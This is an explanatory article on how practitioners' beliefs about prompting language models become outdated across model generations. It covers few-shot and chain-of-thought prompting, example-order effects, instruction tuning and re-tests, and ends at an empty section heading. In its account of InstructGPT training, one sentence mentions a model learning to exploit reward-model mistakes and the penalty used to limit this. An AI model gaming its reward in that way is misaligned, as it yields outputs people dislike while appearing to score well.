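# How Practitioners' Intuitions About Language Models Go Out of Date

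## What practitioners believe about language models, and how the models have changed

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who build with them learn mostly by trial what a given model can do and how to ask for it. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish long jobs as it neared the limit of how much text it could take in at once. They built software that cleared the accumulated text and restarted the model with a handover note. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, did not rush, and the engineers wrote in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* that the resets "had become dead weight".

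A practitioner intuition is a working belief about how a language model behaves that someone has formed by using models rather than from theory. Such a belief can be sound, as the engineers' was about Sonnet 4.5. But people tend to learn something about one model at one time and then repeat it as a fact about language models in general.

Some of these beliefs are about what models can't do, such as "it cannot multiply" or "it loses the thread on long jobs". Others are about how to prompt them, such as "give it examples" or "tell it to check its work". For example, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that providing examples "remains the single most powerful prompting tip I know". He was commenting on new advice from OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, to try prompts without examples first.

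A belief about how to handle a model usually includes a belief about its limits. People supply examples, for instance, because they expect the model to misread a bare description. The two kinds of belief go out of date unnoticed for different reasons. If people think a model cannot do a task, they stop asking for it and don't find out when a new release can. But they keep using a favourite prompt, and when they get a good answer they credit the prompt, even if the model no longer needs it.

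### Tokens, prompts and worked examples

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. It might read "unbelievable" as "un", "believ" and "able", and a long number as a few groups of digits. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts writing, such as "Translate 'cheese' into French". In most products, it also includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer adds and the user never sees. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once.

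Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt pairs "sea" with "la mer", "oysters" with "huitre" and "the window" with "la fenetre", then gives "cheese" followed by dots. A capable model answers "fromage". The only instruction is to fill in the dots, so only the pairs show that the task is translation. The examples don't permanently change the model, so the next user has to supply them again. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no examples.

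Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the best-known example, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt contained a solved example with only its final answer. When the example also showed its intermediate steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Users soon found a simpler version that leaves out the examples and adds "Let's think step by step", which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also records.

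Researchers measure what chain-of-thought prompting contributes by comparing it with a direct-answer baseline, the model's accuracy when it answers without written reasoning. If a model scores 60% directly and 75% with chain-of-thought prompting, the technique adds 15 points. If a later model scores 92% directly, the technique can add at most 8 points, even if it works exactly as before. Much prompting advice may lose its value because baselines rise in this way.

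### From continuing text to doing jobs

A base model is trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. The standard example is GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a context window of 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples on most tasks.

Users noticed that GPT-3 did not reliably do what they asked. In *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022), the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike describes a typical case. When a user asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, GPT-3 responds with more requests of the same sort, about climate change or the big bang. This is a reasonable continuation, because a page that contains one such request may well be a list of them. People therefore learnt to write prompts whose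 most natural continuation was the answer they wanted, and including examples was a dependable way to do this. Brown and colleagues reported that on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model follow requests, usually from example answers and human ratings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, hired labelers wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them. The labelers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

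The result was InstructGPT, which users could simply ask for what they wanted. Labelers preferred its outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers. In its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company estimated that the extra training had used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. It concluded that this training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. So some of what people had taken for limits of GPT-3 were difficulties in prompting it. Later chat models such as GPT-4o are also instruction-tuned.

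A reasoning model is a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its working before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Users no longer had to ask for the working. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of the o1 models as a specialized extension of the "think step by step" prompting trick, which a paper had introduced in May 2022.

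Users of o1 waited, then saw a summary of reasoning that OpenAI kept hidden, and then often got a much better answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, while the full o1 solved 74%. But on some ordinary language tasks, the company's own testers did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek published more about its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its intermediate model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned strongly, but its working was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then added thousands of examples of conversational working and ran further rounds of training to produce R1.

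Since then developers have increasingly run models as agents, which act as well as answer. This takes a harness, the software that provides the loop, tools, memory and rules for running a model as an agent. The model writes a request, say to open a file or run a test. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the job is done. Developers now train models on such tasks as well as on questions. In late 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 49% of the software problems in the test set SWE-bench Verified with only a command line and a text editor, which was a record at the time, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026).

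Users went from asking models for single replies to giving them whole jobs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends that 2026 model for work that would take a person hours, days or weeks, and warns that trying it only on simple tasks will make it seem less capable than it is. Practitioners formed new intuitions about when agents stop too soon or build more than anyone asked for, and they wrote many of these intuitions into code. An Anthropic engineer who worked on a harness for long coding jobs observed that every component of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do on its own.

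These kinds of training have accumulated. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available in late 2026, follows instructions, works as an agent, and has reasoning permanently enabled. At high effort settings, it reasons before almost every reply. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still suggests asking for step-by-step reasoning, but as a fallback for when the developer has turned off a model's built-in reasoning.

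A model generation is a set of models similar enough in training and ability that experience with one usually carries over to the others. Version numbers do not reliably show which models belong to the same generation. For example, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 share a version number, but the engineers' belief about context limits did not carry over from one to the other.

### Four ways a belief can go out of date

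A belief can become false, unnecessary, or harmful to follow, or it can turn out to hold only for some model families.

The beliefs that most clearly become false are those about what models cannot do. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with a harness that gave them extra tools. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that it had finished the game from raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids.

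Beliefs about how to handle a model more often become unnecessary, meaning that the old practice still works but a prompt without it works equally well. Context resets are an example, though the engineer quoted above, slightly more guarded than his colleagues, wrote that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the early stopping. Unnecessary practices still have drawbacks. Each reset added delay, extra tokens and more machinery to maintain.

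Careful practitioners can make a newer model perform worse by keeping instructions that fixed a real fault in an older one. Some earlier Claude models failed to use a tool when they should have, so developers wrote instructions beginning "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when", which worked. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, and Anthropic warns that such wording may now make them use the tool too often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly warns that old prompts that spell out every step can add noise or produce mechanical answers on the newer model. Both warnings are advice from the models' developers, which is weaker evidence than a published measurement.

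Finally, a belief can hold for some model families and fail for others sold at the same time. Anthropic recommends asking its models to verify their work before finishing, except for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work and wastes time and tokens if told to. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, from the Product Compass newsletter, captured the instructions that Anthropic's coding product sends to different models and found a similar split. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 received a prompt about 70% shorter, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still got the full list of rules.

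Whether examples help a language model depends on the model and the task, which the advice "give it examples" leaves out. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* says that reasoning models often need no examples. Yet according to *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with thirty when sorting product reviews into five grades. Anthropic still counts examples among the most reliable ways to control the format and tone of an answer. But in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), an engineer at the company reports that examples of how to use a tool now limit the newest models to a narrow range of approaches.

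A new release can need more prompting than the last. Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, and cautioned in its guide to that series that customers who liked the unrequested extras of earlier models might have to ask for them.

### Putting dates on a belief

A belief's expiry is the release date of the first model for which it no longer holds. Its detection lag is the time between that date and the first public evidence that the belief has expired.

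The expiry and the lag both depend on exactly how the belief is stated. One example is the belief that language models solve fewer than half the problems on the AIME. It was still true after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, because that model averaged 44.6%. OpenAI published the full o1's score of 74% the same month but didn't release the model to developers until December, so the evidence came before the expiry and the lag was negative. With InstructGPT, the evidence probably came after the expiry. OpenAI had offered versions of it for testing since January 2021, a year before publishing the comparison with GPT-3. If the early versions already made document-shaped prompts unnecessary, the belief that such prompts were needed had a lag of about a year, during which anyone with access could have found out that it was no longer true.

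An expiry date also marks only when a belief first failed. A belief can be wrong about the strongest model and still be correct about the cheaper one that a company uses.

One kind of evidence for this is the re-test, which repeats an earlier test, or a close variant of it, on later models. For instance, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave several newer models 198 doctoral-level science questions to see whether chain-of-thought prompting still helped, and found that its value varied considerably with the model. A re-test can show that a belief has failed for the models and tasks tested, but it can show when the belief first failed only if the researchers included the model on which that happened.

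A vendor's guide shows what the developer advises at the time. The developer knows how its model was trained and has private test results, but it is also selling the model. Its advice can also reverse. The Decoder, a news site, noted that OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 put role definitions ("you are a tax adviser") back at the top of the recommended prompt after people had dismissed them as outdated. When a developer deletes instructions from its own product, that is stronger evidence than advice, because its customers will notice if the deletion was a mistake.

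Surveys record what people believed at a certain date, whether or not it was still true. A researcher can compare a survey with a re-test from the same period to see how many people still held beliefs based on the previous generation of models.

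## Prompt tricks of the GPT-3 period and the effect of instruction tuning

GPT-3 only continued text, so its users wrote a request as the start of a document that would naturally go on to contain the answer. Ouyang and colleagues listed typical prompts for GPT-3 and for InstructGPT, and both lists include a request to put a passage into words a second grader can follow. The InstructGPT prompt is "Summarize this for a second-grade student:" followed by the passage. The GPT-3 prompt opens with "My second grader asked me what this passage means", gives the passage, and ends with "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand:".

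The GPT-3 version reads as a parent's account of an evening at home, not a request, and it stops just where a plain summary would come. The parent and child are there only to make that summary the most likely next piece of text. Other GPT-3 prompts on the list work the same way. One is a numbered list of baby names that stops after "3.", and another is a series of questions and answers that stops after the last "A:".

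### Documents that could end only one way

Most of these techniques spread through blogs and social media. Reynolds and McDonell tried to turn them into a method in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021). They credited the writer Gwern Branwen with the most comprehensive survey of what GPT-3 could do.

Their main example is the prompt "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. GPT-3 often responded with another French sentence. Nothing in the prompt rules this out, since the passage might be several sentences long. Adding a line break after the French sentence, putting it in quotation marks, or asking for a translation of "this French sentence" made a translation more likely. The most reliable fix was to replace the request with labels, putting "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on a new line after it. Almost any continuation other than an English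 translation would then be odd.

Reynolds and McDonell concluded from this that, in general, a prompt should fit the continuation the user wants and not fit unwanted ones. They reasoned that GPT-3's predictions cover all the ways anyone might continue a text, not just the way one particular person would.

The same reasoning explains why people wrote fictional characters into their prompts. If a user told GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes, it might produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps calling the other wrong and grows more exasperated. Reynolds and McDonell found it safer to write a conversation between a teacher and a student, because people expect those qualities of a teacher. They also had GPT-3 split problems into steps, a forerunner of the prompt "let's think step by step".

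They tested their translation prompts on two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold as Babbage and Curie. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage (smaller) | Curie (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's original format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
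| "French:" and "English:" labels | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A "masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the labels alone beat ten examples in OpenAI's format. Adding one example to the labels made the result worse, apparently because the model treated the example as an earlier part of the same story. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples mostly show GPT-3 which task to do, and do not teach it the task. When GPT-3 failed without examples, its output was often not an attempt at translation. Sometimes it produced blanks, as if for a student to fill in.

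This experiment covered one language pair, and on Babbage the labels alone did slightly worse than OpenAI's ten examples. OpenAI had also reported 38.3 with 64 examples for a model of about Curie's size, a test that Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat. Their experiment shows that OpenAI's scores without examples depended partly on its prompt but, given these limits, it does not show that examples were useless.

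### The order of the examples

The order of the examples in a prompt could determine whether the prompt worked. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters label film reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four solved examples and tried every order of each set. Reordering the same four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In a prompt with two examples, accuracy was 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive one first.

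They traced the swings to three biases. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of it, and words that were common in its training data. When three of the four examples were positive but the last was negative, it labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

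Their remedy, calibration, measures the bias and divides it out. The user replaces the review with an empty input such as "N/A", which should be rated 50% positive. With one prompt, the model rated it 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. The corrected score for each label is its probability for the real review divided by its probability for "N/A". If a review gets 58% positive and 42% negative, the corrected scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to negative. One of the largest gains in accuracy, from 22.0% to 59.7%, came when the full-size GPT-3 sorted the encyclopedia entries by topic without examples. On film reviews with four examples, the same model gained less than a point.

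In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether an order of prompt examples that worked well on one model would also work well on another. They tried all 24 orders of four film reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and accuracy ranged from about 50% to over 85%. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. The rankings of the orders on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the full-size one were almost uncorrelated (0.05), so a developer who had found the best order for one had no reason to expect it to work well on the other.

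Lu and colleagues also found a way to choose an order for the examples without extra labelled data. Bad orders mostly made the model repeat the same label, so they had the model generate test inputs and kept the orders that spread its labels most evenly. This raised accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms across eleven tasks.

The most striking figures in both papers come from small models. In Lu and colleagues' main results on film reviews, the standard deviation across example orders was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and only 0.6 for the full-size model. The full-size model still varied by 7.3 points when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, but the claim that order matters enormously was already too broad in 2021.

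### What a failed attempt can prove

In July 2020 Branwen tweeted a rule about testing GPT-3, which was that sampling can show that the model knows something but can never show that it doesn't. Sampling means having the model generate an output. The tweet is preserved in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on the forum MetaFilter. Branwen added that nearly every time GPT-3 seemed to fail, a different prompt or settings eventually worked.

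The rule follows from what the two claims mean. A model can do something if at least one prompt gets it to do so, so a tester can prove this with a single working prompt. Proving that a model cannot do something would require showing that every possible prompt fails, and nobody can try them all.

Zhao and colleagues tested a prompt containing two example reviews, one positive and one negative. With the positive review first, the model was right 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. With the order reversed, it was right 88.5% of the time. Anyone who tried only the first order would wrongly report that the model can't tell a good review from a bad one.

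Settings can mislead in the same way. Temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one, and at zero it never does. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that GPT-3 can then give the same wrong answer every time, even if generating several answers and ranking them would almost always find the right one. Arram Sabeti, another early user, also concluded in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work.

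The rule needs two qualifications. A success has to be more than luck, so on a two-way question a tester needs many correct answers. Failures are also some evidence, though not proof. If a model has an ability but only one prompt in five brings it out, a single prompt will fail 80% of the time, so one failure is weak evidence that the ability is missing. Ten unrelated prompts will all fail only about 11% of the time, so ten failures are fair evidence. This calculation is hard to apply because testers seldom know what share of prompts would work, and ten versions of the same bad idea do not count as unrelated prompts.

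Some beliefs about what GPT-3 could not do were therefore wrong from the day it was released, rather than made outdated by a better model. Users who saw a newer model do a task on request could easily mistake an ability GPT-3 already had for a new one.

### How OpenAI made GPT-3 follow requests

OpenAI's remedy was instruction tuning, which required examples of requests to train on. GPT-3's users seldom sent requests, so about 40 hired labelers wrote the first ones. Once an early version of the tuned model was in use, Ouyang and colleagues could also collect prompts from its users.

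In the first training step, labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learnt to imitate them. In the second, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train the reward model, which gives any output a single score. In the third step, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers instead of people.

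The reward model learns from pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 such pairs. For each pair, training minimizes −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the preferred output's score, r₂ is the rejected output's score, and σ converts any number into a probability. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring output. The loss is large when the rejected output scores higher, so training moves the scores toward the labelers' ranking.

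In the third step, a model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes and produce text that scores well but people dislike. To limit this, the researchers subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the model's probabilities moved away from those of the first-step model. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, because the tuning had lowered its scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French.

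Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, because the smaller model did what people asked.

The researchers also measured how much good prompting could make up for the missing training. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before every request to GPT-3. The best one they found was the few-shot prompt that lowered labelers' preference for InstructGPT from 85% to 71%, so skilled prompting recovered only some of what the training added.

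The test prompts came from InstructGPT's users and may have favored InstructGPT, so Ouyang and colleagues also ran the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change much. A second set of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

### What became of the old tricks

Instruction tuning made document framing unnecessary but not harmful. InstructGPT also did well on prompts written for GPT-3, and people kept using them. Labelers marked 15.5% of the prompts used to train the reward model as text to be continued. The typical InstructGPT prompts that Ouyang and colleagues list still include a news article followed by "Tl;dr:" and a scripted conversation with a friendly AI assistant that also appears in the GPT-3 list. Some of these users may have wanted a continuation, but others had probably kept a habit that no longer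 helped them.

The order of examples in a prompt still affects accuracy, but much less than it did. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, using ten sets of examples in ten orders for each task. Accuracy varied by a standard deviation of about 2 points when the order changed, nearly as much as when the examples themselves changed. On news stories, the standard deviation averaged 2.7 points, compared with the 7.3 that Lu and colleagues measured for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The comparison is loose because the 2025 prompts had eight examples instead of two, and the older figure also reflects changes in which examples were used.

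Larger models are not always less sensitive to the order of examples. GPT-5-nano varied by 2.3 points, more than many of the small open models. Good orders also still fail to carry over, now between tasks. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another. The bias towards the end of the prompt also persists. *SMMILE* (2025), a test of models that read medical images, found that they still favour the answer in the last example. Li and colleagues could not afford to test the largest commercial models, so the size of the effect in those models is less certain. Later re-tests have examined the separate question of whether to include examples at all.

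A clear prompt helped with GPT-3 by ruling out the wrong kinds of document, and it still helps with a tuned model by ruling out wrong interpretations of the request. For example, one of the InstructGPT prompts asks for a summary of a customer-service chat and adds that it must mention any complaints. Without that condition, a summary that left them out would still be a fair answer. InstructGPT followed such explicit conditions more often than GPT-3 did, so stating them became more worthwhile.

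Many users also concluded from GPT-3 that the exact wording of a prompt matters a great deal even when its meaning stays the same. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the evidence for this came from bad grading. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same questions in 12 wordings. When the grading compared the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across wordings. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model read the written answers and judged whether they were right. The older method had been marking correct answers wrong because they came in an unexpected form.

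Steady averages can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions, and in 73% of cases all 12 prompt wordings led to right answers or all 12 led to wrong ones. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was only 52%. In tests on four models, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that 54% of the variation in individual answers came from the pairing of a particular wording with a particular question. A wording that helps with one question hurts with another, so the effects largely cancel out in the average.

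Sadrieh is more pessimistic than Hua and colleagues, arguing that neither larger models nor instruction tuning has done much to reduce sensitivity to wording. Some of the supporting evidence is old, including a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2, a 2023 model. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews other tests and takes a position between the two. Larger models are less sensitive to wording, but an unlucky wording can still worsen a strong model's performance, and it is hard to predict which wording will do so.

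Results from late 2026 suggest that the effect of rewording a prompt depends largely on how open the task is. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what a model would deal with first in a given situation, and found no statistically reliable change in the choices of four models. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores models on how novel their invented alien creatures are, tested five rewordings of its prompt. One raised the average score of Mistral Large 4 from 5.16 to 7.97, while another barely changed it. A request to imagine something leaves most of the decisions to the model, so a small change in wording can still change how it interprets the task.

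## Testing "think step by step" again on newer models

The advice to make a model reason in writing began with large gains in accuracy. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight arithmetic questions with worked solutions and put them before every problem in four of their five sets of maths problems. For comparison, they gave the same eight questions with only the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 17.9% of the problems after examples with only final answers and 56.9% after examples with worked solutions. A version of GPT-3 improved from 15.6% to 46.9%.

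The gain did not depend on one person's way of explaining. Two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the eight questions, and both sets worked much better than answers alone on LaMDA, another Google model.

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were optional. They first prompted the model with the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and it wrote its reasoning. They then prompted it with all of that text plus "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which it completed. In the baseline, a similar answer cue came straight after the question, so the model tended to answer immediately.

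Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a large InstructGPT model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of math problems that take several operations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Giving the model eight examples with only final answers raised its GSM8K accuracy to just 15.6%, while eight examples with worked solutions raised it to 48.7%.

The wording seemed to matter too. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) searched automatically for a better phrase. The best it found, a longer instruction to go step by step and make sure of the answer, scored 82.0% on MultiArith, compared with 57.5% for "Let's think".

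These results supported two beliefs. One is that a model answers hard questions better after writing out its reasoning. The other is that it will write out its reasoning only if the prompt asks for it. People had little need to tell these beliefs apart in 2022, because models then tended to answer straight away.

### Why written steps help

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so if its reply starts with the answer, it must do all the work before it has written anything. When it writes steps first, each intermediate result becomes input for the tokens that follow. In one GSM8K problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find how many metres he runs in a week. LaMDA wrote down the three numbers and shortened them to "60 meters x 9", which left only one multiplication to reach its answer of 540.

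LaMDA solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems when it gave only the answer and 14.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Wei and colleagues tested other explanations for the improvement. To check whether the model only needed more tokens, they had it write a row of dots before answering, and it scored 6.4%. To check whether the reasoning only helped the model recall useful knowledge, they put the reasoning after the answer, and it scored 6.1%. Writing just the equation did not help on GSM8K either, because the model could not turn a complicated story into an equation in one step, but it did help on simpler sets of problems.

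If this explanation is right, written steps should help most when a problem has intermediate results to keep track of. On problems with a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without them. Smaller models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, mostly did worse with chain-of-thought prompting because they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

Many people nevertheless came to believe that the technique helps with almost any kind of reasoning. To test this, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. Chain-of-thought prompting added an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions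 from many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

Thinking step by step helped mostly with carrying out a solution rather than planning one. Accuracy was higher still when the model wrote the plan and a separate program did the calculation.

The broad version of the belief was wrong from the start. Kojima and colleagues had found no gain on tests of everyday common sense, and on one of them accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

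### The Wharton re-test

By 2025 many models had learnt during training to write out their reasoning. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, the Wharton researchers Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether it was still worth asking for. They used the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond and asked each one 25 times under each of three conditions. One prompt told the model to answer directly, without explanation or thinking, another said "Think step by step," and the third gave no instruction.

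Among the five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt improved average accuracy over the direct prompt by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, could have been due to chance. Accuracy barely changed for the three reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 2.9% and o4-mini 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. The step-by-step prompt also made the reasoning models take 20 to 80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds per question.

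Asking each question 25 times also showed how consistent the models were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got more questions right on all 25 tries when it reasoned step by step, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did 17.2% worse by this measure. A model can improve on average and still become less dependable, which matters to anyone who needs a correct answer every time. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 25 times out of 25 and another 5 times out of 25. If step-by-step reasoning changes these to 23 and 15, its average rises from 60% to 76%, but it no longer gets either question right every time.

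The condition with no instruction is the closest to ordinary use. In that condition, most models reasoned briefly before answering, and Meincke and colleagues concluded that asking such models to think step by step made little difference. The direct prompt prevented this reasoning, so the step-by-step prompt's gain over it overstates the benefit of asking for reasoning.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that ChatGPT models already wrote out their steps without being asked on puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. They also solved most of the puzzles when told to give the shortest possible answer.

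### When worked solutions get in the way

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) also compared the two original forms of the technique with giving the model only the question. The researchers tested three small models on GSM8K, the mathematics specialist Mathstral and the general models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They tried between one and 16 worked solutions, taken either from GSM8K's training problems or from the model's own correct answers to those problems. The table gives the best accuracy for each kind.

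| Model | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" | GSM8K's worked solutions | The model's own worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Mathstral scored almost ten points lower with GSM8K's worked solutions as examples than with no prompt. Pushkin and colleagues think this is because such examples also push the model to copy an unfamiliar style and format. The last column supports this explanation, since most of the drop disappears when the examples are in the model's own style.

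"Think step by step" can still fix the problem of a model answering before it reasons, as Llama 3.1 did on a problem about how much water is in a mixture of two drinks after some has been spilt. Given only the question, Llama began with the wrong answer, "16 liters". It then worked through the problem and reached the correct figure of 15, but kept writing and returned to 16. Its reasoning came too late to help, as in the 2022 test that put the reasoning after the answer.

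Part of the apparent effect of examples was again due to grading. With one of GSM8K's worked solutions in the prompt, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's format. The same responses scored 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer.

Pushkin and colleagues expect that "Let's think step by step" will eventually do worse than no prompt at all. In their tests, the phrase still improved the scores of all three models, but it added only 2.3 points for Mathstral and Qwen2.5, compared with the 30 points that Kojima and colleagues found on the same problems in 2022. The three models are small and date from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence about the largest current models. The two gains also have different starting points, because the 2022 baseline cued an immediate answer and the 2026 baseline left the models free to reason.

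### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the letters of a word, such as checking whether it is a palindrome. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with its thinking mode off and 0.819 with it on. Gemma4-31B scored about the same in both modes. *SyntaxBench* attributes Qwen's lower score mainly to variation in the form of the output on tasks the model had already mastered, so the drop may not reflect bad reasoning.

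*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped when the model had to work out what a speaker really meant. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and on simple physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right and further thinking could replace it with a wrong one.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about what other people believe or intend. Models failed more often when their reasoning was longer. This may be partly because models write more when a question is hard, but limiting the number of reasoning tokens also reduced the failures, which suggests that the length itself caused some of them. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with reasoning length up to a point and then falls.

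There are also large gains outside mathematics. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) asked models about sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On the hard questions about deeply nested sentences, Claude's accuracy rose from 18.0% to 58.8% with its thinking mode on. Working out who chased whom requires keeping track of several intermediate results, which fits the explanation for why steps help in arithmetic.

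### A baseline that already contains the effect

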